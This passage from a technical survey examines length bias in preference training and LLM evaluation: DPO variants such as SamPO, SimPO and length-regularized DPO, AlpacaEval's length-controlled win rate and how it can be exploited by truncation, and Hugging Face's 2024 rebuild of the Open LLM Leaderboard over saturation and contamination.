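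They think a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rates higher, and then fails to learn the subtler features of good answers. The two curves fit this explanation, but they come from a single dataset, and the argument depends on win rates judged by GPT-4. Human judgments would have made it more convincing.

The main experiments also used only one size of model and two datasets with short answers. In an appendix, Park and colleagues tried Phi-2, a 2.7B model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, the data behind Zephyr and Tülu 2. Ordinary DPO lengthened its MT-Bench answers by only 9%, from 252 to 276 tokens. The penalty reduced them to 269 tokens and left the score almost unchanged, at 6.50 compared with 6.48 without it. Because there was little length to remove, this test is weak evidence about the penalty, but it does show that DPO does not always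 double answer length.

The paper ends by suggesting that many open models on the leaderboards gave long answers because of the same process, but it does not test any of them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) later tested Tülu 2 and found that DPO lengthened its answers at all three model sizes. It also found that DPO's gain was smaller but did not disappear against answers of similar length.

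### Sums over tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, put part of the blame on the loss itself. Written out token by token, the implicit reward is

$$u(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A longer answer has more terms in the sum. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer by 0.02 and left the rejected answer unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 if the chosen answer has 100 tokens and 0.6 if it has 300, even though the change per token is the same. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when it is shorter, and so learns more from pairs in which the chosen answer is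 longer.

A larger margin lowers a pair's gradient weight, which in this example is 0.35 for the long answer and 0.45 for the short one. But the long answer also contributes three times as many tokens to the gradient, which more than makes up for its lower weight. The argument therefore holds here, though less strongly than it appears from the margins alone.

Their best evidence is an experiment on UltraFeedback. They ran DPO on Tülu 2 13B with two subsets of 27,000 pairs each, one where the chosen answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. The model trained on longer chosen answers averaged 51.0 on five tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. Ordinary DPO on the other subset seriously damaged the model, which averaged only 40.6 and scored 6.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against 37.9 for the model trained on longer answers.

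Their remedy, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, SamPO draws 100 of the 300 at random and drops the rest from the sum:

$$u_{\text{SamPO}}(y) = \beta \sum_{t \in S(y)} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $S(y)$ is a random set of $\min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ token positions in the answer. With this change, the average for the model trained on shorter chosen answers rose from 40.6 to 49.7. The pairs were the same, so the number of tokens in the sums must have caused most of the damage.

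SamPO, which removes length from the reward, affects answer length less consistently. With Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues, it cut the average answer from 250 tokens under DPO to 113 and raised the win rate over the SFT model from 74% to 83%. On the Reddit summaries, it also raised the win rate, from 61% to 66%, but the average summary grew from 54 to 70 tokens.

Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators assess a 72B model on reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. The annotators accepted 78% of its answers after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a judge model, although the annotators only marked answers as acceptable or not.

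### Averages in place of sums

A simpler way to stop long answers from counting more is to divide each sum by the number of tokens. This gives length-normalized DPO, which the developers of Tülu 3 later adopted. It replaces the implicit reward with

$$u_{\text{avg}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Averages are much smaller than sums, so averaging also shrinks the margins. Lu and colleagues tested a version that multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers to restore the scale. They preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the differences between tokens.

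Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and removed the reference model. Their reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability that the trained model assigns to the tokens of an answer. With $a(y)$ for that average, which is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by $|y|$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big) - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

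The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −100, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a total of −60. The rejected answer has the higher total, but the chosen answer has the higher average per token, −1.0 against −1.2. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value inside the logistic function is $2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so training still has to widen the gap between the rewards to reach the target margin.

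One argument for this reward is that average log-probability roughly guides what a model writes, whereas DPO trains a different quantity. Meng and colleagues examined UltraFeedback pairs in which a DPO model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. In almost half of these pairs, the model gave the chosen answer a lower average log-probability.

Dividing by length was essential to SimPO. Without it, the length-controlled (LC) win rate of a model built on Mistral 7B fell from 21.5 to 11.9. This rate estimates how a model would score on AlpacaEval if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The model wrote long, repetitive text because training had to inflate the probability of the chosen answer whenever it was longer than the rejected one. A long answer nearly always has a lower total probability than a short one.

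A long answer is improbable under both the model being trained with DPO and the reference model, so the ratio of the two probabilities cancels part of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues measured how strongly average log-probability rose with answer length. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without division by answer length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO falls between the two SimPO versions, so its sum over tokens is partly corrected for length. The correlation doesn't predict how much a model writes, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

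Lu and colleagues tested all of these methods on two models with UltraFeedback, using nearly the same settings for each. Lengths are in tokens.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B, LC win rate | Length | Llama 3 8B Instruct, LC win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after SFT or release | 10.0 | 262 | 22.9 | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 372 | 23.2 | 422 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 13.4 | 250 | 27.4 | 377 |
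| Length-normalized DPO | 14.5 | 283 | – | – |
| SimPO | 7.8 | 336 | 31.3 | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6 | 339 | 32.0 | 375 |

On Tülu 2, DPO lengthened answers by 42%. The penalty removed all of that growth but lowered the score somewhat, length-normalized DPO removed most of it and lowered the score less, and SamPO removed less than a third but scored highest. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already put through SFT, RLHF and DPO, ordinary DPO added no length. Meng and colleagues also found no added length when they trained that model on pairs of its own answers. The starting model evidently has a large effect on how much DPO lengthens answers.

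The choice of settings may partly explain SimPO's collapse on Tülu 2, where it also cut the GSM8K score from 40.6 to 29.6. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO needs careful tuning. When they tuned every method, SimPO beat both DPO and length-regularized DPO in all four of their training set-ups. Length-regularized DPO's LC win rate was 2.3 points higher than ordinary DPO's on one Mistral model and 0.6 points lower on a Llama 3 model.

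SimPO could also make answers too short. On the Anthropic dialogues its answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case it answered "Sure!" where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. A judge known to favour long answers can apparently also favour answers too short to be useful, at least when the alternatives are poor.

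### Repeated rounds of DPO

Answers grew even longer when developers ran DPO in several rounds, training each time on the latest model's own answers as ranked by a reward model. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* reports growth from about 2,060 characters after the first round to about 5,600 after the third, although training on the model's own answers should help if the cause is a mismatch between the preference data and what the model writes. Each round uses the latest model as its reference, so the loss no longer keeps answers near their original length, and any bias toward longer answers in the reward model can add to the growth every time.

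The model was asked why the moon is visible during the day. Its answer opened with a promise to explain in detail and began a numbered list. One item was the false claim that the moon is always in the sky during the day.

iLR-DPO, the method in the paper's title, uses Park and colleagues' loss function with $\alpha = 0.02$ from the second round on. The table compares its results with those of the same procedure without the length penalty. GPT-4 Turbo assigned the MT-Bench scores here.

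| Training | Raw win rate | LC win rate | MT-Bench | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 6.41 | about 5,600 |
| iLR-DPO | 50.3 | 50.5 | 7.02 | 2,045 |

The version without the penalty has a raw win rate 7 points higher, so a developer who looked only at that score would have kept it. But it does worse on the other two scores, and its MT-Bench score is below the 6.59 of the model that training started from.

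The penalised model's GSM8K score fell from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. The cause could be shorter worked solutions or the two extra rounds of training on chat. The paper doesn't report a GSM8K score for the unpenalised model, so we can't tell which.

The same loss was less successful in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), where it shortened an iterative DPO model's answers only from 1,709 to 1,613 characters, with nearly the same AlpacaEval score. The $\alpha$ was half as large, and the answers were not excessively long to begin with.

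### How long an answer should be

All of these losses treat every prompt alike, though some questions deserve long answers. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) showed the problems this can cause. The paper is about reward models for RLHF, not DPO, but the same objection applies to a fixed $\alpha$. Its example of a question that needs only a short answer is what gives garlic its spice, while someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a longer answer.

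An ordinary reward model agreed with human choices 62.2% of the time. A model that suppressed the influence of length everywhere did better on questions where length shouldn't matter but much worse where it should. Its overall accuracy fell to 57.9%. A third model, which learned from the prompt how much weight to give length, reached 63.2%, a small gain over the ordinary model. It also led to shorter answers after reinforcement learning, 228 tokens compared with 261. Bu and colleagues did not find runaway length in every model and dataset they tried.

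Another option is to let the user set the length. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models struggle to follow explicit length instructions. Their response-conditioned DPO (Rc-DPO) changes the Bradley-Terry model behind the loss instead of adding a penalty. They train on an augmented dataset so that the preference model separates preferences about an answer's content from whether its length meets the request. They report less length bias and better adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets.

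Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, keep an added term like that of length-regularized DPO but learn its size from the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(u(y_w) - u(y_l) + \theta_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\Big)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is the estimated bias of annotator $k$ towards long answers. If $\theta_k$ is 1, the gradient weights at the start are 0.27 and 0.73, as in the earlier example. On about 31,000 judgments by 227 people, the method removed roughly half the length DPO added, with no loss in judged quality.

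Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes alone aren't enough to determine the overall size of the bias. The votes can be used to tell whether one annotator favours long answers more than another does. But if all annotators favour long answers, those answers may be better or the annotators may share a bias, and the votes would be exactly the same in both cases. In their experiments, Ferrara and colleagues start training with every $\theta_k$ at zero, and the result stays near the reference model's share of long answers. They call the choice of starting point a normative decision.

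Anyone who sets $\alpha$ in length-regularized DPO makes the same decision by hand. iLR-DPO applied no length penalty in the first round because most of the top models on AlpacaEval wrote about 2,000 characters, and it used the penalty in later rounds to keep answers near that length.

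## April 2024: the length-controlled win rate

Model developers had a reason not to use length-aware training as long as AlpacaEval ranked models by raw win rate. AlpacaEval's developers therefore corrected the score for answer length. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, they made length-controlled (LC) win rates the default on 12 March 2024 and kept showing the raw ones. Dubois and colleagues published the method in April.

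### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues estimated how a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This score can't be observed directly, so they used a method from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with "what if" questions.

Replacing one model with another can change the judge's preferences in two ways. The new model's answers may have better content, which is a direct effect. They may also be longer, and the judge may prefer them for that reason. Length is then a mediator, meaning that part of the effect of changing models comes through length.

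A medical researcher has a similar problem if patients on a new blood-pressure drug also lose weight, since weight loss lowers blood pressure too. To isolate the rest of the drug's effect, she has to estimate what the patients' blood pressure would have been if their weight had not changed. Statisticians call the effect with weight held fixed a controlled direct effect. The LC win rate estimates the same kind of effect, with answer length in place of weight.

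The corrected score also had to stay between 0 and 100 and keep the raw win rate's symmetry when the two models swap places.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability. For instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to baseline $b$'s is

$$q = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right),$$

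where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences.

The model term represents how good the judge finds the model's answers after accounting for the other two terms. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline and $\psi_m$ is how strongly that difficulty affects model $m$'s chances. For example, if the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, were much better at coding than at other tasks, most models would lose more often on coding instructions. Difficulty doesn't depend on the model being evaluated, but including it removes variation that would make the estimates of the other terms less precise.

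In the length term, dividing by $s$ puts the length differences on a common scale. The formula doesn't subtract the average, as standardizing usually does, because zero has to mean that the two answers are equally long. The tanh function then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Dubois and colleagues expected extra length to matter less as the difference grows, and tanh levels off in this way, from 0.76 at one standard deviation to 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three.

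To get the LC win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions over the 805 instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right].$$

Suppose a hypothetical model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its model term is −0.8, its length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.6, and the example omits the instruction term. The length term is $0.6 \times 0.762 = 0.457$, so the total is −0.343 and the raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.343)$, or 41.5%. Without the length term, the total is −0.8 and the LC win rate is 31.0%. If the answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would be 44.5%, and at three it would be 44.9%, but the LC win rate would stay at 31.0%.

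The formula has the properties of a win rate because swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, and $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. It also gives a predicted win rate for any pair of models on the leaderboard, including pairs that the judge never compared.

### How the parameters are fitted

Each model has three coefficients ($\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$), and each instruction has one difficulty value. With 128 models, there are 1,189 parameters to estimate from 103,040 judged comparisons. The baseline's coefficients drop out because every model is compared with the same baseline.

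The fitting has two stages. First, a joint regression over all models, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1, estimates the difficulty values. A separate regression for each model then keeps those values fixed and estimates the model's three coefficients from its 805 preferences by minimising the cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression. Dubois and colleagues add cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to reduce overfitting.

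The developers fit the regression to each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change other models' scores. Updating the difficulty values with every new model would be slightly more accurate, but they preferred to keep existing scores stable. The regression uses preferences they had already stored, so old entries needed no new GPT-4 judgments.

Each model has its own $\phi$, so the regression estimates the effect of length by comparing that model's answers with each other. If the model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is much longer than the baseline's, $\phi$ is positive. This is a reasonable way to measure length bias, but a model may write most about the subjects it knows best. The regression would then count some of the model's knowledge as an effect of length and remove it from the score.

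### Tests with concise and detailed answers

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether the prompt could still affect the score. They asked six models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, LC | Usual, raw | Usual, LC | Detailed, raw | Detailed, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
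| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5, version of November 2023 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The baseline model's raw win rate ranged over 41 points, and its LC win rate over only 10. Across the models, the normalised standard deviation over the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. (AlpacaEval's documentation gives about 21% and 6%.)

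The improvement varied by model, however. Mixtral's LC score hardly moved, but the range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and the range for GPT-3.5 grew slightly. Asking for detail still raised Claude 2.1's LC score by 5 points, enough to match that version of GPT-4. On raw win rate, the same request had put Claude 2.1 almost 9 points ahead.

Some of the remaining variation in the score may reflect real differences in quality. A concise answer can omit things a reader wants, and a model asked for detail may include a relevant fact it would otherwise leave out. A perfect correction for length would keep those differences in the score, so it would not reduce the range to zero.

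### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models on both. Correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 2 places instead of almost 4.

This was the highest correlation with the Arena that Dubois and colleagues knew of for any automatic benchmark. But the evidence that the correction improved the ranking is only moderate. The bootstrap p-value was 0.07 for the difference from the raw win rate and 0.06 for the difference from MT-Bench, both slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The developers had also compared several corrections on this same correlation, which tends to inflate the figure for the one they picked.

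Correlation with the Arena can't show whether equal length is the right basis for comparison either. Arena voters see answers at their natural lengths and may prefer long ones. If so, a score with no length bias might correlate less with the Arena than a slightly biased one. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards long answers was stronger than the voters', and that removing it was better than leaving it in.

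### Who moved

Most entries gained points, because the baseline's answers were longer than theirs. These are some of the changes on the leaderboard of 19 March 2024:

| Entry | Length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | +8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 0 |
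| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 1,469 | 21.8 | 27.6 | −1 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

With the length correction, Snorkel's DPO model went from leading GPT-4 by 11.3 points to trailing it by 8.1, mostly because GPT-4 gained 14.6 points (calculated from unrounded figures, so slightly more than the table gives). Snorkel's score fell by only 4.9, leaving this 7B model level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If the LC estimate is about right, length explains why Snorkel's model ranked above Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, but not why it scored as high as 30.

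That 30.0 still includes the gain from choosing the best of 16 answers. For Samba-CoE-v0.2, this selection raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points and the LC win rate by 3.9, so the length correction removed only a quarter of the gain.

Dubois and colleagues observed that the biggest losses in rank were among open models trained on preferences. They considered this consistent with the idea that such models had exploited the length bias. The three models they list with the largest point losses do have PairRM in their names, after the small ranking model behind Snorkel's preference data. However, the model they list as losing the most places was Guanaco-13B, which its developers had tuned without preference data. It dropped 12 places after losing only half a point because scores near the bottom are so close together, so its fall is weak evidence of how much length had helped it. A model can also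 benefit from a judge's bias without anyone intending it, since ordinary DPO can lengthen answers by itself.

The size of the correction also depends on more than average length. Samba-CoE-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat wrote answers of similar length, but Samba gained 5.8 points and Qwen gained 10.1. The difference comes largely from each model having its own length coefficient, so the accuracy of an LC ranking depends on how well those coefficients are estimated.

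### Two simpler corrections

People in the AlpacaEval community had already proposed other corrections. Viet Hoang Tran Duong suggested a length-balanced win rate, which averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on those where it is shorter. If a model wins 40% of the 700 comparisons where its answer is longer and 20% of the 105 where it is shorter, its raw win rate is 37.4% and its length-balanced win rate is 30%.

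This method needs enough answers in both groups. If the model wrote a shorter answer only five times, those five comparisons would account for half its score.

The other proposal, from Galambosi (one of the developers of the LC win rate) and a Twitter user called Teortaxes, was a length-normalized win rate, which divides the raw score by a function of length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results with a logistic function of the average length difference.

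| Score | Sensitivity to prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version did worse than the LC win rate on all three measures. The length-normalized version came close on the first two and did better on the third, which is how much a model can gain by cutting its answers short. It is also simpler, because it needs no fitted coefficients for each model.

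Dividing a win rate by a length factor has the drawback that the result is no longer a win rate. Suppose a model gives longer answers than its opponent and wins 70% of comparisons, and the divisor is 1.2 for the model with longer answers and 0.8 for the other. The two scores become 58.3 and 37.5, which don't add up to 100. A model with shorter answers and a raw win rate of 90% would score 112.5. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression partly for this reason and partly because it estimates a clearly defined quantity.

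### The truncation exploit

The third column of that table concerns an attack on the length correction. The attacker cuts all of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression is then fitted to data in which short answers always lose and answers of equal length usually win, and a large length coefficient fits such data very well.

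Suppose 760 of 800 answers are cut short and always lose, while the 40 left whole win 80% of the time. The raw win rate is 4%. A regression without regularization could attribute all the losses to length and predict an LC win rate of 80%, because only the 40 whole answers match the baseline's length.

When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the LC win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty specifically on the size of the length coefficient $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the LC win rate of the truncated answers to 12.2%. The penalty is weak enough that the scores of ordinary models hardly changed.

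A score of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. Truncating GPT-4's answers would have been pointless, though, because its full answers scored between 30.2% and 38.1%, depending on the version. Researchers found more damaging attacks from late 2024 onwards.

A milder form of the exploit's effect could occur without cheating. If a model gives short answers to questions it can't answer well, the regression may attribute some of the answers' weakness to their length and score the model too high.

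### Does a longer answer contain more?

Setting the length difference to zero assumes that an answer's length could change without affecting the rest of its quality. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues object that length affects the judge mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy.

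They tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Length alone evidently didn't decide GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. According to the published version, repeating the same answer three times won only 13.0% of comparisons, and padding with broad, unrelated details won 9.3%. Answers written in response to a request for thorough coverage won 66.3%, and those written in response to a request for only the crucial points won 16.0%.

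This is good evidence against the crudest account of length bias, but weaker evidence for the split into two components, because an instruction to be thorough changes the length, the amount of information and probably the structure of an answer at once. The entropy measure also rises with word count, so it can't easily separate the effect of information from that of length.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images often favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was over 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%. The finding concerns images, but GPT-4 could make the same mistake with a detailed text answer that it can't check.

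*RATE* (2024) uses another method to separate the effect of length from that of other features. It estimates how a feature affects a reward model's scores by comparing versions of the same answer rewritten by a language model. A naive estimate compares different answers that happen to be long or short. For length, the naive estimates were much larger, probably because long answers also tend to differ in other ways. The LC regression also relies on naturally occurring differences. If it has the same problem, its length coefficients are too large, and it scores models with long answers too low and models with short answers too high.

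### Matching lengths instead

Hu and colleagues proposed matching answer lengths before judging rather than adjusting the score afterwards. For their method, AdapAlpaca, they had GPT-4 Turbo write five new sets of baseline answers, the first with answers of 0–200 words, the second 200–400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge then compares a model's 150-word answer with a baseline answer from the first set, and its 500-word answer with one from the third.

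Twenty-five people who work with language models compared the same answers, with five assigned to each part of the data. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts, the last of which asked for relevance and logic as well as detail.

| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Raw | LC | People, matched baseline | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
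| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is unreliable because it differs from the first column by 7 to 24 points, much more than the raw win rate does. This comparison is unfair, because the first column records human judgments of answers of different lengths, while the LC win rate estimates the result at equal length. The fourth column is a better standard, and the LC win rate differs from it by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

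Hu and colleagues repeated the study with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, and the errors followed the same pattern for all three models. The LC win rate was higher than the human result at matched lengths when the answers were concise, and lower under the other two prompts. This pattern would be expected if the regression corrects too much for length. The errors were largest for concise answers, where Llama's LC win rate was 25.7 and the human result was 7.2.

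Part of the gap may arise because the two methods compare answers at different lengths. The LC win rate estimates the result if both answers had the baseline's length, whereas AdapAlpaca compares them at the length of the model's answer. A model that writes poor 100-word answers might write better 360-word ones.

AdapAlpaca's scores were within 1.2 points of the human ones in all nine cases. That is close given how often GPT-4 and people disagree on individual pairs, but a second group of annotators would be a useful check. In the human scores, Qwen's concise answers did slightly worse against the short baseline answers than against the usual ones (8.6% compared with 9.2%), although shorter answers should normally be easier to beat.

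The study included a more favourable test of the LC win rate as well. Hu and colleagues scored the five new sets of baseline answers as if they were separate entrants:

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The same model wrote all of these answers, so a good correction should give them similar scores unless length made them better or worse. As length increased from 146 to 708 words, the raw win rate rose by 50 points and the LC win rate by about 10. At 913 words, the LC win rate dropped sharply. The longest answers may have been worse, since their raw win rate also fell a little. But hardly any of them can have been close to the baseline's length, so the regression had almost no data near the length at which it predicts the win rate.

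Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of DPO's gain for Tülu 2 remained when answer lengths matched. DPO raised the 7B model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on AdapAlpaca. The gains were 6.5 and 5.1 points at 13B, and 8.3 and 7.0 at 70B. Roughly two thirds to five sixths of the improvement therefore did not come from comparing DPO's longer answers with a baseline of fixed length.

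Matching answers by length also has drawbacks. A new entry needs new judgments against the matching baseline answers, and a model told to write 900 words may pad an answer that needed only 200. Bands of 200 words are also coarse, since a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word one. Closer matching quickly reduces the number of usable pairs. *reWordBench* (2025) compared only answers that differed by at most three tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs per test. With that few pairs, a win rate has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, and one of the paper's three results, 52%, is indistinguishable from a tie.

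Matching answers by length doesn't resolve the original objection either. If a longer answer is better because it tells the reader more, AdapAlpaca gives no credit for the extra information, just like the LC win rate. In Hu and colleagues' study, the raw win rate came closest to people's preferences between answers at their natural lengths, usually within about 5 points. It was also the easiest of the three metrics to raise by asking for more words. Someone choosing between two finished models might reasonably use the raw win rate, provided neither developer had trained for length.

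*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts don't determine how long an answer should be, and proposes stating a length limit in the instruction. The judge then has a standard for length that doesn't depend on the baseline. The researchers also varied the requested length for one DPO model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that its LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The LC win rate was therefore still somewhat sensitive to length, though answers of different lengths may also have differed in quality.

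Regression has stayed in use because it needs no new answers or judgments. Arena-Hard-v2, a later benchmark with a judge model, has an option to include length as a feature when it turns pairwise judgments into scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses that option to check that its method's lead over other ways of controlling length was not due to length.

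## June 2024 to March 2025: the Open LLM Leaderboard is rebuilt and then retired

Hugging Face could not adjust scores for contamination the way AlpacaEval's developers could for length, because nobody knew how much of a model's score came from questions it had already seen. So in June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved the old results to an archive.

### Why the old tests had to go

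In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, who maintained the leaderboard at Hugging Face, gave three reasons for rebuilding it. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests no longer separated the best models. Some newer models had probably trained on test questions or very similar ones, especially from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which appeared in fine-tuning datasets. Several tests also contained errors.

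These problems overlap. In an interview for Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, pointed out that people lose marks on MMLU partly because some of the official answers are wrong. If 5% of them were wrong, someone who knew every subject perfectly would score 95%, and a model that scored 98% would have to give the official wrong answer on at least 3% of the questions. It is hard to see how it could do that so often without having seen the answers.

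The most important error for chat models was in GSM8K, where the Harness treated a colon as the end of the model's answer. If a model began with "Let's solve this step by step:", the Harness stopped there, found no final number and marked the problem wrong. A model that started calculating immediately was more likely to reach its answer. Extra words, which helped on AlpacaEval, could therefore lower a model's GSM8K score. DROP had a similar fault: a full stop ended the answer, which cut off decimals.

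Some models, mostly from 01-ai, the Chinese company behind Yi, had scored 0 on GSM8K because of the colon and then did decently on the harder mathematics test that replaced it. This makes both gains and losses in the older GSM8K scores harder to interpret. A Mistral fine-tune could have gained points by learning to write solutions without colons, and the 1.6 points that go-bruins lost after DPO do not necessarily mean that its arithmetic got worse.

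### The six new tests

Four of the six new tests are multiple-choice, and the Harness still scores them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. Fourrier said this was much cheaper than having models write answers. On the other two, MATH and IFEval, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. None of the six tests uses a judge model. Fourrier advised against them, partly because they favour long answers.

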